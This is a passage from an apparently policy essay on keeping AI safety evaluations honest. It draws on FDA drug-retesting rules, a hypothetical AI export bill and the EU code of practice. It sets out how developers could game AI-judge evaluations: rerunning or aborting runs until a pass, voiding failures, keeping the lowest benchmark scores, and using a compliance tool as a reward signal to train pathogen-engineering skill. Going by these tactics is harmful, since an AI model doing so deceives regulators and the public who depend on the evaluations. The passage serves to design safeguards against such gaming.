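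Tests that use microorganisms are a better comparison for AI evaluations than chemical tests are. Their results vary naturally, so the New Jersey court accepted Barr's procedure for retesting and averaging the results. The FDA also allows a test method to define several measurements as one test with one result, if it does so in advance. An AI evaluation could likewise define five full runs as one test.

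This also explains why the FDA warns against averages even though averaging is usually the best way to combine an AI judge's runs. The FDA objects to averaging a failed result with retests the company ran because of that failure. On the 200-item test with a threshold of 190, a system with an expected score of 188 passes less than 8% of the time if the developer plans three runs and averages them. It passes about 27% of the time if the developer stops after a first run that passes, and otherwise adds two runs and averages all three. A reported average of three runs could come from either procedure.

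Three other differences make AI harder to regulate than drugs. A tablet contains a definite amount of codeine, but experts may disagree about whether a borderline reply is harmful, so more testing can't always settle the question. A developer can also change one line of a chatbot's instructions and call it a new system, while a drug batch stays the same between tests. And a program can rerun a judge hundreds of times overnight, whereas a laboratory test takes an analyst's time and uses up material.

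### Fixing, logging and counting the runs

To keep developers from stopping at the first pass, the rules should require them to file a plan with an outsider before the first run. The plan would state the number of runs, the rule for combining their results, and the evaluator settings described in the section on pinning. This reduces flexibility and may require runs that turn out to be unnecessary, although a sequential test can stop early under a rule chosen in advance. A plan alone doesn't prevent a developer from carrying it out four times and reporting only the best result.

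A complete log closes this gap, as long as it includes runs the developer aborted. Suppose the developer of the 188-point system watches the verdicts and cancels each run as soon as it can no longer reach 190. A log of completed runs would then show only passes.

The testing service should therefore number each run when it starts. Any missing number would need an explanation, much as the New Jersey court made Barr explain any gap in the series of batches it used to show that its manufacturing was reliable. At a 1993 workshop, FDA official Paul Vogel said companies must keep even results they have shown to be invalid, according to the Pink Sheet's trade report *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*. The Pink Sheet reported that a later consent order required Barr to tell the FDA about any out-of-specification result within 30 days of obtaining it, unless it could clearly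 attribute the result to laboratory error.

Logging takes few resources, but the records may contain trade secrets or dangerous replies, so outsiders' access may need limits. Logs also can't capture practice runs that someone does privately on a copy of an open judge.

Test attempts should count against the product, not the particular file the developer submits. Otherwise, a developer can add a space to a prompt, rename the system and restart the count. Under this rule, someone has to decide when a change is large enough to make a new product, and developers will argue that their changes are large enough.

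A tester can avoid much of that argument by making each attempt slightly harder to pass than the last. Suppose the tester wants at most a 5% chance of ever passing a product that stays below the standard. The first attempt could have a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and so on. These chances add up to less than 5% however many attempts the developer makes.

In the 200-item example, an average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.0 item. The product would need to average about 192.0 on the first attempt, 192.2 on the second, 192.5 on the third and 193.0 on the fifth. Earlier failures therefore do little harm to a developer who fixes a real problem. A dishonest developer could still get back to the first-attempt threshold by submitting the product through another company.

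### Stating a cause before a retest

A run may go wrong because the server crashes, the provider switches the model, or the judge's output breaks off before the verdict. A tester should be able to void such a run, but only after recording the fault and the evidence for it. Noise in the judge's verdicts shouldn't count as a fault, because the planned number of runs already allows for it.

A developer could look for faults only after a run fails. If the developer of the 188-point system found an excuse to void and repeat half of all failed runs, the system's chance of eventually passing would rise from 24% to 39%. To prevent this, someone who can't see the score should decide whether a fault voids a run, and the same fault should void a passing run too. This takes staff time and delays the result. A developer could still cause faults on purpose, but an unusual number of them would show up in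 a log.

The FDA also says that analysts who notice an obvious mistake should document it immediately and not finish the test just to see how it comes out. An AI tester who sees that the judge is running with the wrong settings should likewise stop before learning the score.

### Who runs the test and what the developer sees

Several of these rules work only if someone other than the developer controls the evaluator. The FDA suggests that a second analyst carry out retests, mainly to check the first analyst's work. Having a second person run the same AI judge adds nothing, so an outside tester helps only by deciding which runs happen and which ones count.

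Outside testing costs money and requires the developer to share access to an unreleased model. A developer could also hire three firms and publish only the most favourable report, or keep hiring a firm known to be lenient. The plan should therefore name the tester in advance, and the tester should send every result to whoever makes the release decision. The FDA similarly expects outside laboratories to report all results to the customer if they can't explain a failure.

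Keeping some test items secret stops the developer from tailoring the system to them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that a model has trained on them. Secrecy also makes failures harder to fix, since the developer can't tell from a score alone which replies failed. It doesn't prevent plain reruns from working, because a developer can get a lucky verdict without knowing the question.

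Publishing the judge's flip rate shows readers how much a score could move by chance. Measuring it by grading 200 saved replies ten times takes only 2,000 verdicts. A low average can hide a few items with flip rates near 50%, so the report should give the figures for borderline items separately. For drug tests that combine several measurements, the FDA also wants a limit on how much the measurements may differ, and the company should not use the result if they exceed it. For AI tests, a result voided in this way would have to count as an attempt. Otherwise, a developer could choose a noisy judge and get an uncounted retest whenever its verdicts varied too much.

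### A 1% error limit in a law

A law that relies on an AI evaluator needs to say whether its error limit applies to one run or to the final decision. O'Keefe and Frazier offer a hypothetical bill of this kind, which would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Testing for that second condition now relies heavily on human experts, whom small companies may not be able to afford. The bill would therefore take effect only after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can decide which models the bill covers.

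The system would need false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each. A false negative means wrongly deciding that the law doesn't cover a dangerous model. O'Keefe and Frazier put the figures in brackets to show they are only examples, and they don't discuss repeated runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of missing a dangerous model, ten runs have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one wrong clearance. To keep that chance at 1% over ten runs, the false-negative rate per run would have to be about 0.1%.

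An average of 1% can also come from very different kinds of error:

| How a 1% false-negative rate arises | Dangerous models cleared at least once in ten runs | Chance for each affected model |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses every model 1% of the time | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| It misses 2% of models half the time and never misses the rest | 2.0% | 99.9% |
| It always misses 1% of models | 1.0% | 100% |

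Fewer dangerous models get through in the second case than in the first, but the developer of a borderline model can be almost certain of getting it cleared. In the third case, the error is a consistent bias, so reruns make no difference.

The law could instead cover a model if any run flags it. This would remove the incentive to rerun the test, but a harmless model with a 1% chance of a false alarm per run would have a 9.6% chance of falling under the law after ten runs. A better wording would apply both limits to the final decision, after all the reruns that the law allows, and require separate results for models near the boundary.

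Proving that a system meets even the simple version would be hard. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to test it on 299 of them without a miss. The government is unlikely to have that many different models known to help novices engineer pathogens, and small variations on a few models would not be independent evidence.

The fee wouldn't discourage repeated attempts either. The sample wording limits it to $10,000 per evaluation, so ten attempts would cost at most $100,000, or 1% of the smallest training budget that the bill covers. The wording also requires the tool to be available on fair terms to all firms subject to the law, which helps small companies but makes it harder to limit attempts.

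O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms using approved compliance tools could get some legal protection, such as a presumption that they obeyed the law. A firm should lose this protection if it gives the tool incomplete or misleading information, or knowingly manipulates it into a false finding of compliance. Rerunning an honest submission until it passes might not count as either, since every input would be true, so a law would need to name the practice explicitly.

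In a footnote, they raise a more serious danger. Someone could use the tool's answers as a reward signal to train an AI model to be good at engineering pathogens. This would take many evaluations, so logs and limits on attempts would protect against it as well as against lucky passes. Checking users' identities would also help, but it would raise costs for the small firms the proposal is meant to help.

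### What current official texts require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers part of the problem. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can also show in another way that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026.

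Companies that follow the safety chapter promise that their model evaluations will be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. The chapter lists repeated runs under different conditions as one way to show that a result is sound, and it tells companies to give testers enough computing power for reruns. Its appendix on evaluations doesn't specify how many runs a test needs, how closely they must agree, or what companies must do with runs they don't use.

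The code has stronger rules on independence, generally requiring outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep test items secret. A company can go without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones despite an early search, or if the new model is "similarly safe" to an older one already put through the process.

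One condition of that second exception is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A company could try to meet this condition by running the benchmarks several times and keeping the lowest scores. The code calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, but gives no figure. Low scores alone wouldn't be enough, because the company must also have no reason to expect new dangers from the model.

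The AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies to the product and does not specify a number of test runs.

US and UK guidance is voluntary. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose best practice document builds on NIST's AI 800-2 guide. The network's document advises evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when choosing how many trials to run, but doesn't specify a number. It also advises them to record what they change in a test between runs, why, and how the changes affected the results. These records would expose many selective retests, but the document mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes red-teaming, refusal tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, which means much of the safety testing that uses AI judges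 is outside its scope.

### The case for allowing retests

Strict rules against retesting can block safe systems. According to BioPharm International, a trade magazine, it is plausible that 5% of drug tests fail even though the product meets its specifications. If an AI system had to pass 20 independent tests with the same rate of false failures before release, a safe system would fail at least one of them 64% of the time. A ban on retests would then block most safe releases, or push testers to lower the thresholds.

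Repeating an evaluation from the beginning could also cause a month's delay. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Companies may respond to such burdens by testing less. The Pink Sheet reported that Joel Davis, a former FDA official, warned at the 1993 workshop that drugmakers might drop optional tests if inspectors applied the Barr ruling too rigidly. An AI developer that has to publish every failure has the same reason not to look for problems.

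There is no scientifically correct number of retests. *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, a column by the statistician Torbeck, concludes that the seven-out-of-eight figure from the Barr case "may be as good as any". Choosing the number before the first result matters more than the exact number, though with too few runs many good systems will still fail.

Repeating a test is sometimes the more cautious choice. Testers checking whether a model can help with a dangerous task may try many prompts and report its best performance, because a criminal would also try many prompts. A developer who wants the model to look harmless would prefer to report its worst. The rules should therefore stop developers from discarding unfavorable results, whether the scores are high or low.

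Once a drug company has rejected a batch, the FDA sets no limit on further tests to find out what went wrong. AI developers could likewise run as many diagnostic tests as they want, as long as none counts towards release. The official test would use a fixed number of new runs on items the developer hasn't seen, so lucky results in the diagnostic tests would not carry over.
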